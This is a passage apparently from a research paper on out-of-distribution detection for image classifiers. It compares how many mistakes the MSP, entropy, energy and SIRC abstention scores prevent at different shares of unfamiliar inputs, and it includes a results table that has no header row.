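|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 103 | 133 | 99 |
| 10% | 132 | 131 | 155 | 124 |
| 30% | 199 | 187 | 199 | 174 |
| 50% | 266 | 243 | 243 | 224 |

All four detectors prevent many mistakes. With 10% OOD inputs, the classifier would give 271 wrong answers if it never abstained. But energy prevents fewer mistakes than the MSP unless at least 30% of inputs are OOD, and fewer than entropy unless at least about 51% are. These thresholds are lower if answering an OOD input is more harmful than misclassifying a familiar one. If it is ten times as harmful, energy beats the MSP once about 4% of inputs are OOD, and beats entropy once about 9% are.

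SIRC outperforms energy at any share of OOD inputs and any relative weighting of errors, but its lead on OOD images is small and holds only on average over the nine collections. On microscope images of colorectal tissue, energy accepted 5.00% and SIRC accepted 26.97%. An operator who expects unfamiliar inputs like these could reasonably prefer energy, even though it is weak at finding ordinary errors.
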